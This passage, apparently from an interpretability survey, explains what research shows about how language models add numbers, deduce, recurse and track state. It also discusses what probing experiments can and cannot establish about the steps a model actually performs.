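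In each model, the activation for a number a is close to a combination of nine quantities. One is a itself, which gives a straight line. The other eight are cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure a generalised helix. The period-2 part separates odd numbers from even ones, and the period-10 part follows the last digit.

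Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by adding angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error could give 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, so the same error is less likely to change the last digit. The model needs no separate step to carry the ten from 6 + 9, because that ten is a full turn on the period-10 circle, which leaves the position unchanged, and is already included in the sum on the period-100 circle.

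To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. Patching in the real activation at the best layer raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. A patch built only from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. This control makes it unlikely that the helix is flexible enough to fit anything, as Sutter and colleagues' recodings of random networks were.

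Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

In GPT-J, patching 20 of the 448 attention heads produced about 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. *All for One* (2025) also reports that mental arithmetic happens at the last token, using information brought in from the other tokens, so this arrangement doesn't seem unique to GPT-J.

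The evidence is weakest for the second step. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that the model starts with helices for a and b and produces a helix for a + b, but they couldn't isolate the computation in between. They suspect that it uses the angle-addition identities. This needs checking because the Pizza networks also start with circles for a and b and end with one for a + b, but use a different method. The third step, and the claim that the model holds some representation of the sum before it answers, don't depend on whether the model uses those identities.

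The helix only partly explains how these models handle numbers. On three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than principal component analysis. The helix for a + b also had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and concluded that each model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each push the output a little towards plausible answers.

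Most of the detail comes from Llama3-8B, in which Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activity, the circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance by their measure. They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers.

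Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain range. Each neuron contributes only a little, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

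Two ablation experiments support this account. In one, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons assigned to a rule. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. In the other, they switched off neurons for the rules that should apply to a given problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules was enough to bring accuracy almost to zero.

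The evidence that the neurons matter is stronger than the evidence that the rules' names are accurate. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by looking at activity patterns, and they assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped with the rule's problems by more than 60%. A neuron labelled "first number is even" can therefore be inactive on many problems whose first number is even. The rules also explain the model's mistakes only weakly. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain the errors, although the neurons did give the right answer slightly less total support.

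### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are largely compatible, because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the period-2 part of the helix, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a period-10 wave in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves like these to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J. The fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features to add, but think these features are only part of the mechanism.

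A procedure can also look like a bag of rules when you examine it one neuron at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite an analysis of Pizza networks by Yip and colleagues, who found that the MLP neurons together approximate an integral, which converts a wave in half the sum into a wave in the sum. A researcher who plotted those neurons individually would see many partial patterns and could easily miss the integral. Something similar might happen in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18, but nobody has shown this.

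The accounts conflict over whether the rules work in sequence. "Clock" implies that the model builds a representation of the sum and then uses it, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination. The patching results favour a sequence, at least in GPT-J, because a helix for a + b at the last token strongly affects the answer, and some MLPs seem to build the helix while others use it. But Nikankin and colleagues also find neurons that prepare information for later layers, so the accounts don't differ very much.

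Failures would also have different causes under the two accounts. A Clock works for every pair of numbers, apart from noise, whereas a collection of rules can fail on pairs that no rule covers. GPT-J's score of 80.5% is compatible with either explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same model, which seems the safest reading for now. The stronger claims, that a model adds by one trigonometric algorithm or that it has no algorithm at all, both go beyond the evidence.

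### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds by combining an estimate with a memorised fact. They gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph for the answer. To name the features, they plotted each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends only on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

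The graph contains two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination of last digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Both paths then raise the score of the answer 95.

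Neither path could give the answer alone. "Near 92" fits about ten numbers, and "ends in 5" fits 85, 95 and 105, but together they leave only 95. The estimate can be anywhere from 91 to 99, since every value in that range is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. The model also gets the tens digit right without carrying, because the estimate reflects the full size of both numbers and so already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

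Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature. The model has memorised the single-digit addition table, and this feature is one entry in it. They found the same features active when they asked the question in a chat, where the model afterwards described carrying the one.

This circuit shares something with both earlier accounts. Its features are heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, because each responds to a pattern in the inputs and promotes a set of answers. They also separate rough size from last digit, much as the helix does with its line and small circles. But the graph alone doesn't show whether the model uses angles, because a feature's plot shows when the feature is active and not how the model computes that activity.

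### The same feature in tables and citations

The feature for 6 + 9 is active in many kinds of text that contain no sums. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute when a measurement period ends. The period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45.

Another is an academic citation, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". Here 36 is the volume number of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. The feature is active because 36 ends in 6 and 1959 ends in 9, although neither 1959 nor a plus sign appears in the text. In the graph for this prediction, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the simple sums. These combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

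To test the feature's role, the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is the expected result if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence for the label, because replacing a feature that merely accompanied arithmetic, or that had something to do with citations, would not be expected to produce an 8.

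The result of an addition can also serve as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but when other features detect that the expression has another step, the model uses the 9 in the multiplication instead. The label "says 9" would therefore be wrong here, though someone who had seen only simple sums might reasonably choose it. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition.

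### Long numbers and the carry

A model has little need to carry when adding two-digit numbers, since a rough estimate can be enough. Longer numbers are harder. Some models also split numbers into single digits and write the answer from left to right, the reverse of the school method. Such a model must compute any carry into the leftmost column before it writes the other digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the incoming carry and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The exact value for the hundreds column is

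14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues call the unrounded value the carry potential. It is the total of everything to the right of the column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, divided by 100. It is similar to the "near 92" path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since both are estimates of size that determine a digit.

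If the estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. For example, if three columns to the right add up to 9, 9 and 9, the carry potential is 0.999 and nothing carries. If the last adds up to 10 instead, the potential is 1 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's off-by-one errors were common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them. Exact column-by-column carrying would not be expected to produce this pattern. The best-fitting curve had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, a true value of 0.95 would produce a false carry about 16% of the time.

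Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry directly. They took cases in which a column's digits gave 3 before the carry, so that a carry of 1 made the answer 4 and a carry of 2 made it 5. They pushed last-layer activations along the direction from the first group to the second. The output changed from 4 to 5, and smaller pushes were enough in cases where the model had already made an off-by-one error. This is weaker evidence that "carry" is the right label for the direction, because the two groups also differ in their answer, and by the last layer the model has nearly chosen its output. A direction that represented only "5 rather than 4" would probably give a similar result.

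In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column's own sum and the carry potential from the activation, then recomputed the digit from those two values. When they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the probe's column sum instead. This suggests that the model handles single columns well and mostly fails at the carry, provided that it uses what the probes read. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced a full circuit.

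*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives further evidence that models treat columns separately. It identifies different circuits for different digit positions and confirms their roles with interventions. If a model does work on each column separately, it must still pass information between columns whenever a carry occurs. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which swaps numbers and operators between prompts to see where the model uses them, describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

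### Which labels fit

All of these networks can be labelled "adds" if the label refers to the function they compute and states the range of inputs it covers. Labels for procedures need stricter conditions. A network "carries" only if an amount from one column changes the next column. It "looks up" a result only if it has stored that result for a particular combination of inputs, and it "rotates" only if it turns the angle for one number by the angle for the other.

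A network "carries" only if an amount from one column changes the next. It "looks up" an answer only if it has a stored result for that particular combination of inputs, and it "rotates" only if it turns the angle for one number by the angle for the other.

| Network | "Adds" | "Carries" | "Looks up" | "Rotates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock network | Yes, modulo 113 | No | Only before it generalised | Yes |
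| Pizza network | Yes, modulo 59 | No | No | No, it averages |
| GPT-J | Yes, with errors | No sign of it | Partly, as many small rules | Possibly |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59 | Yes | No | Yes, for the last digit | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes, with errors | Yes, as a rounded estimate | Not tested | Not tested |

"Looks up" is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku only for the pair of last digits. The model doesn't seem to have stored 36 + 59 = 95 as a single fact, and a reader who took the label to mean that it had would wrongly expect the model to fail on unfamiliar sums. "Carries" is the hardest label to judge for Qwen3-4B. It is fair if it means that the columns on the right affect the digit on the left, but wrong if it means the school procedure, which finds each carry exactly before moving to the next column and would not make more errors at 0.95 than at 0.5.

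## How language models deduce and recurse

A language model can complete "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" without using either premise, because the claim that men are mortal appears often enough in its training text. It would give the same answer if it had deduced it from the premises. "Deduces" and "recurses" describe how a model reaches an answer, so correct answers alone can't show that it does either.

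Deduction here means applying a rule regardless of content. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whether the letters stand for men, pilots or invented words. A model that deduces should reach the valid conclusion even when the words are unfamiliar or the premises are false. To do this, its internal activity must mark each word's role in the rule separately from the word itself. If a researcher changes the role in that activity but keeps the words the same, the model's conclusion should change to match.

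In recursion, a procedure calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. To work out 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)), you set the first multiplication aside to evaluate the bracket, then set the addition aside to evaluate the inner bracket. You need a record of what you set aside so that, when you reach 20, you know to add 3 and then multiply by 2. A model that recurses should apply the same procedure at each level, keep a record of the levels it hasn't finished, and handle any depth of nesting in the range claimed for it.

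### Climbing a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a procedure much like deduction in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*). Each prompt lists the edges of a random tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal node and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

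The trained network starts at the goal and works back towards the root, a method called backward chaining. Each node has only one parent, so this avoids the choice at every fork that a model starting at the root would face. The network's first layer copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child. Later layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. If the current node is 9 and the prompt contains an edge from 4 to 9, a deduction head finds that edge and copies 4 to the last token. The next layer can then find the parent of 4. The network has six layers and uses the first one for copying, so it can climb at most five edges this way.

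To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with the output it produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant step, such as two edges above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance. This is strong evidence for the label "climbs one level", since the rest of the tree had changed.

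The label fits less well on longer paths. There the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at otherwise unused positions, such as commas, and joins them at the last token. As a fallback, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This heuristic ignores where the goal is, but it often works because a node with no children can't lead to a distant goal. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, and report that other orders seem to produce minor variations.

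### Finding the right rule

The tree network learned a single task. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for a similar sequence of steps in general-purpose models, using problems like this one:

A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

The models answered with a short proof that began with the relevant fact, "A is true". Before writing that first letter, a model has to find the right rule and then the right fact. Changing the question from C to E changes the correct first letter from A to D, so the researchers could patch activations from one prompt into the other and see which ones changed the answer.

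In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the researchers identified 13 attention heads in four groups. One group finds the rule that the question is about, and another moves this information to the end of the prompt. A third group finds the relevant fact, and the last picks the letter to write. When the researchers gave every other head its activations from the prompt with the other question, the 13 heads still produced 94% of the model's usual preference for the right letter over the wrong one. Leaving out any one group removed most or all of that preference.

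These results support the sequence of steps better than the label "applies the rule for *or*". The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B only on "or" problems. In the example, a model could find the first letter by looking for a true fact among those the rule mentions, without representing "or". If the rule said "A and B implies C", the relevant fact would instead be that B is false. Gemma-2-27B had to solve both "and" and "or" problems, and it has additional heads that attend to these two words and strongly affect the answer when one word replaces the other. This is better evidence of a logical rule, though the model wrote correct proofs for only 86% of the problems.

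Accuracy poorly predicted how cleanly a model separated the steps. Three-layer transformers trained on the task had nearly perfect accuracy, but they mixed processing the facts with writing the proof. The larger models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, whereas a linear probe could already read part of the answer from the second layer of a small model.

### Syllogisms and believable content

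Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct answer is C, but the model starts by favouring B:

1. Some heads find "A are" in the first premise and raise the score of the letter that followed it, B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears twice.
3. A suppression head lowers the score of B.
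4. Further heads carry information about the letters to the end of the prompt, where C now scores highest.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of inference. The label "avoids the repeated term" fits these steps at least as well as "deduces". The prompt "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" could separate the two labels. The premises support B and not C, but a model that only avoids the repeated term would answer C.

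The circuit doesn't depend on particular letters. It still worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "all" with "each". It was also sufficient to restore the model's performance on true premises, such as those about men and mortality. On false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but not sufficient.

Kim and colleagues also changed the first term, which shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, and found more evidence that content interferes. The change made no average difference to the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but it lowered that preference by 0.66 on the model's scoring scale when they were real words. The effect varied widely (standard deviation 1.27). They attribute the drop to other heads that bring in world knowledge.

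Even without that interference, "deduces" would be too broad for GPT-2 Medium. The researchers tested it on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. Its accuracy reached 60% on only four forms and was 4% on one. Some later models did better than GPT-2 Medium on the original form, and others did worse. With letters, GPT-2 Medium got 67%, Pythia-1B got 30% and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 100%. Qwen also got 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones. Like GPT-2 Medium, it suppresses the repeated term, but at a different token. All the models compared have fewer than two billion parameters, so much larger ones may work differently.

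### Rules over symbols

Random words make it harder for a model to rely on what it knows. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third:

cup, lamp, cup
tree, salt, tree
frog, desk, …

The model has to infer a rule from examples, which isn't deduction, but it then has to apply the rule to words unrelated to the earlier ones. If the examples follow the pattern ABA, it should complete "frog desk" with "frog", whereas the pattern ABB would make the answer "desk". The model got 95% of the answers right.

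Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark the last word by its role, as an A or a B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the completed examples to predict the role of the missing word. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the incomplete example.

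The researchers' main test separates a word from its role. "Cup, lamp, cup" (ABA) and "lamp, cup, cup" (ABB) both end in "cup", but that last "cup" is an A in the first and a B in the second. If the activation at the last "cup" represents its role, patching it from one prompt into the other should move the model towards the other rule's answer, and it did. Disabling the attention heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

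This is good evidence that the model applies a rule to roles, at least for these two patterns. But the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contain some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why content affects language models' reasoning.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show that a model can do this kind of task almost perfectly with or without such a mechanism. They trained small transformers from scratch. In one condition, any word could be an A or a B. In another, each word was always an A or always a B, so a model could identify the pattern just by recognising the third word. Models in both conditions did almost perfectly on new prompts like those in their training.

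The researchers then changed the role at the third word by subtracting the average activation for one pattern and adding the average for the other. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model switched to the other pattern's answer. It was 98% when words could play either role and near 0% when every word had a fixed role.

Reversing the words' roles at test time can also show that a model relies on the shortcut. Models trained with fixed roles failed this test when their vocabulary had only 100 words but passed when it was larger. Fixed roles therefore make the shortcut possible but don't force a model to depend on it.

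A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model might represent roles at another position. The flip rate with 100 words and no fixed roles was only 5% when the models first became accurate, but it rose sharply after much longer training. This late rise resembles the delayed change in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition.

"Symbolic" also covers more than one procedure. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in their transformers, but not the other two groups. Their models apply the rule by rotating the activation at the last token so that the right word is where the output layer reads it. A network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, by a method nobody has worked out.

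"Deduction" is a fair label when changing a role changes the conclusion, changing the content doesn't, and both hold across the stated range of rules. Testing only with unfamiliar content is too weak, because GPT-2's suppression circuit passes that test with letters. The test prompts also have to include cases where the rule and the likely shortcut give different answers.

### How much fits in one pass

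The number of layers in a transformer limits recursion but not single-step deduction. During a pass, every layer runs once, in order, and each normally has its own weights. The model can therefore only imitate recursion by having several layers that do the same job, as the tree network does. If each step needs the result of the one before, each needs a later layer, so a problem with enough nested steps will need more layers than any given model has.

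The limit depends on the method, though, because some long chains can be shortened. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and give the final order. A model that applied eight rearrangements one at a time would need eight steps in a row. It can instead combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and the fours into one rearrangement equivalent to all eight:

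((a₁a₂)(a₃a₄))((a₅a₆)(a₇a₈))

Combining eight rearrangements in pairs takes three rounds, because all the pairs in a round can be combined at the same time. A hundred rearrangements take seven rounds. The grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same, because combining rearrangements is associative.

Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what patching and probing should show under several possible methods, then compared these predictions with models trained on sequences of 100. They found no sign that any model worked step by step. Some models matched the grouping method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a kind of grouping to find the right order among those left. Sometimes two models learned different methods even though only the order of their training data differed.

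The evidence is against labelling any of these models "applies each rearrangement in turn", though that would be the natural label for all of them. The evidence is less conclusive about what the models do instead. The researchers say that the predicted patterns are necessary for each method but don't prove that a model uses it. Errors on long sequences provide some independent support. Accuracy drops steeply beyond roughly the training length, and the models that first work out odd or even still get that part right at lengths where they get the full order wrong.

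Grouping delays the limit but doesn't remove it. For five objects, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Tasks that combine several simpler tracking tasks can also take more layers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer can handle such a task by stacking the layers each part needs.

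### A nested bracket

Brackets are a standard test of recursion because each one has to close in the right order. "[()]" is valid and "[(])" isn't. The usual program for checking them keeps a stack, a list to which it adds each opening bracket and from which it removes the latest one when the matching bracket closes. For "[{()", the stack changes like this:

| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | Depth |
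|---|---|---|
| [ | [ | 1 |
| { | [ { | 2 |
| ( | [ { ( | 3 |
| ) | [ { | 2 |

The next bracket can open a new pair, but if it closes one it must be "}". Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so counting is enough to find it. Counting could also be enough for the whole task if there were only one type of bracket, but with several types the model also has to know which bracket is the latest one still open.

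In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many two-layer transformers on brackets and found that accurate ones usually don't have the attention pattern a researcher might expect from a stack. In that pattern, an attention head at ")" attends to "{", the bracket that now has to close. Earlier work did find heads like this.

They also prove that a model doesn't need it. Suppose the first layer has computed the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then attend equally to every bracket, provided that the vectors for a matching pair cancel out. In "[{()", the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, which leaves "[" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. The MLP can pick the deeper one and predict "}". An attention map would look uniform and show no sign of a stack, even though the sum of the vectors contains everything that would be on the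 stack.

An attention map that does look like a stack isn't conclusive either, because attention weights show where a head reads from but not what later parts of the network do with the information. Wen, Liu and colleagues prove more generally that inspecting one component alone can mislead, since a large random network can be cut down to approximate any given transformer. They don't object to studies of whole circuits, and their condition about matching pairs concerns how parts of the network work together. Training models to satisfy that condition more closely improved their performance on longer strings.

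The label "keeps track of open brackets" is true of the network with uniform attention, but "recursion" would be false because the network builds the record that recursion needs in one sum and never applies a procedure to its own result. In the proof, the width of the MLP grows with the square of the maximum depth, so deeper nesting takes more neurons, whereas a recursive program could use the same few lines at every level.

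### Learning recursion from examples

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, studied recursion in which every call works on a smaller piece, so the procedure must eventually stop. One of their tasks is adding 1 to a binary number, which has three cases:

- The number 1 becomes 10.
- If a longer number ends in 0, change that digit to 1.
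- If a longer number ends in 1, change that digit to 0 and add 1 to the digits before it.

The last case calls the procedure again. For 1011, the final digit becomes 0 and the procedure runs again on 101. Its final digit also becomes 0, leaving 10, which becomes 11. Putting the two zeros back gives 1100. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) points out that a person could learn the procedure from a few examples that cover the three cases.

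Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, which learned shortcuts rather than the full recursion. The shortcuts worked on most inputs but failed on ones that were rare in the training data. The researchers reconstructed the shortcuts and used them to explain the failures.

A high score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model can add 1 to a binary number only if the number ends in five or fewer 1s. Only one in 64 randomly chosen long binary numbers ends in six or more 1s, so the model would score about 98% without having learned the general rule. The score would support the label "adds 1 to most binary numbers", but testing the model on numbers like 10111111 would show that the label "recursion" was wrong.

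### Keeping the record in text

A model can get past the limit set by its number of layers by writing down its steps, because each new run through the layers can start from what earlier runs wrote. The number of dependent steps can then grow with the length of the text, up to the amount of text the model can read at once. The text can also record where to return.

In the tree problem, for example, a model can start at the goal and write down one parent at a time until it reaches the root, then write the path in reverse. No single pass has to cover the whole path, but the model has to recognise the root and switch direction there. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses transformers that learn to do this.

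*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that a transformer can carry out a harder procedure, a logic solver called DPLL. The solver guesses whether a statement is true, follows the consequences, and backtracks to an earlier guess if it reaches a contradiction. The paper constructs a transformer whose written steps match the solver's, including the backtracking. The transformer is built for a chosen maximum problem size, and the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

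Writing the steps down doesn't ensure that a model carries them out correctly. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 write out recursive computations, the models sometimes performed a step wrongly or never stopped. These are old models, and newer ones may be much more reliable, but the errors show that a model can have room to write out the steps without having learned the procedure.

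"Recursion" can be a true label for the model and its text together, even when it is false for any single pass. For the label to be true, the model has to apply the same procedure at each level and use the written record to decide where to return. Whether the written steps reflect what the model computed is a separate problem, but its use of the record is easy to test. A researcher can stop the model partway through a nested problem, change the note marking which step to return to, and let it continue. If the model returns to the new step, it is using the record. If it carries on as before, it may have written the record only because such text usually includes one.

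## Why a readable quantity may not be a performed step

A model can write out a step without using it, and its activations can likewise contain a quantity that plays no part in the answer. Suppose a researcher finds 13 in the activations of a model that is converting 53 to base 4. Dividing 53 by 4 and rounding down gives 13, but finding the number doesn't show that the model worked it out or went on to use it, and the label "divides by 4" requires both.

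### What a probe measures

The usual way to look for a quantity is to train a probe, a small classifier or formula that reads it out of activations. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation x at one layer and token, and notes the true value of the quantity each time. A linear probe predicts that value with

prediction = w · x + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but doesn't change the language model. To choose between categories, the probe learns a separate w and b for each one and picks the category with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts not used in training. The result is an accuracy for categories and usually R² for numbers. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

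A high probe score shows that the activation contains enough information for a simple formula to recover the quantity. The model may have computed the quantity, or the probe may have. Like the recodings that Sutter and colleagues tested, a flexible enough probe can perform the computation in place of the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. For comparison, they made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

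selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that low selectivity means we can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the model lacks the property.

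*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on the control task comes entirely from the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the random labels equally well from any activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second, probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't precisely measure how much the probe did by itself.

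### Reading sums and errors

Arithmetic suits probing because the researcher knows the correct value of every quantity. In 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used interventions to study where language models do arithmetic, and their results pointed to the later MLPs. Other researchers have since read numbers and their individual digits from activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked whether probes could also read the right answer when the model was about to give a wrong one.

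They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model gets only about 1% of these wrong, so they chose 800 sums balanced between those it got right and those it got wrong. Their probes predicted the hundreds digit, the first digit the model writes, from the activation at the equals sign.

In the last few layers, the best probes identified the digit the model was about to write roughly 92% of the time. Probes trained to identify the correct digit instead scored above 90%. A probe that could read only the model's own answer would have found the correct digit about half the time, so the activations contain information about the correct sum that the model's output doesn't reflect.

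A probe that used a single linear formula and rounded the result to the nearest digit failed at every layer. A probe that projected the activation onto a plane and read off an angle did about as well as an MLP, which suggests that the digits lie in a circle, like the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A probe can therefore fail because it assumes the wrong shape.

Sun and colleagues also considered whether the probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, MLP probes could read each digit of the two inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did well only in much later layers. A probe that could add should have succeeded as soon as both inputs were available. This is reasonable evidence that the model contributes something between those layers, although later layers might only arrange the inputs in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably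 refine partial, noisy information about the result.

That information is useful even if nobody knows how the model uses it. Probes trained to predict whether the model would be wrong were over 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They were still about 85% accurate on steps the model wrote while solving word problems. When the researchers used one of the probes to flag suspicious steps and asked the model to redo them, it corrected up to 11.8% of the flagged errors. These results don't establish that the model knew the right answer, because Sun and colleagues never changed the activations to see whether the information about the correct sum affected anything.

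### Reading the plus sign

If every addition in the data contains "+" and every multiplication contains "×", a probe for the operation can score 100% by detecting the symbol. This is possible even when the probe is applied at the equals sign, because attention can copy information about the symbol there whether or not the model then adds.

A control task that assigns each symbol a random category would expose the problem. With only four symbols, a probe could memorise the random categories as easily as the real operations, so its selectivity would be close to zero. But the researcher still wouldn't know whether the activation also represents the operation, because the symbol and the operation always occur together in this data.

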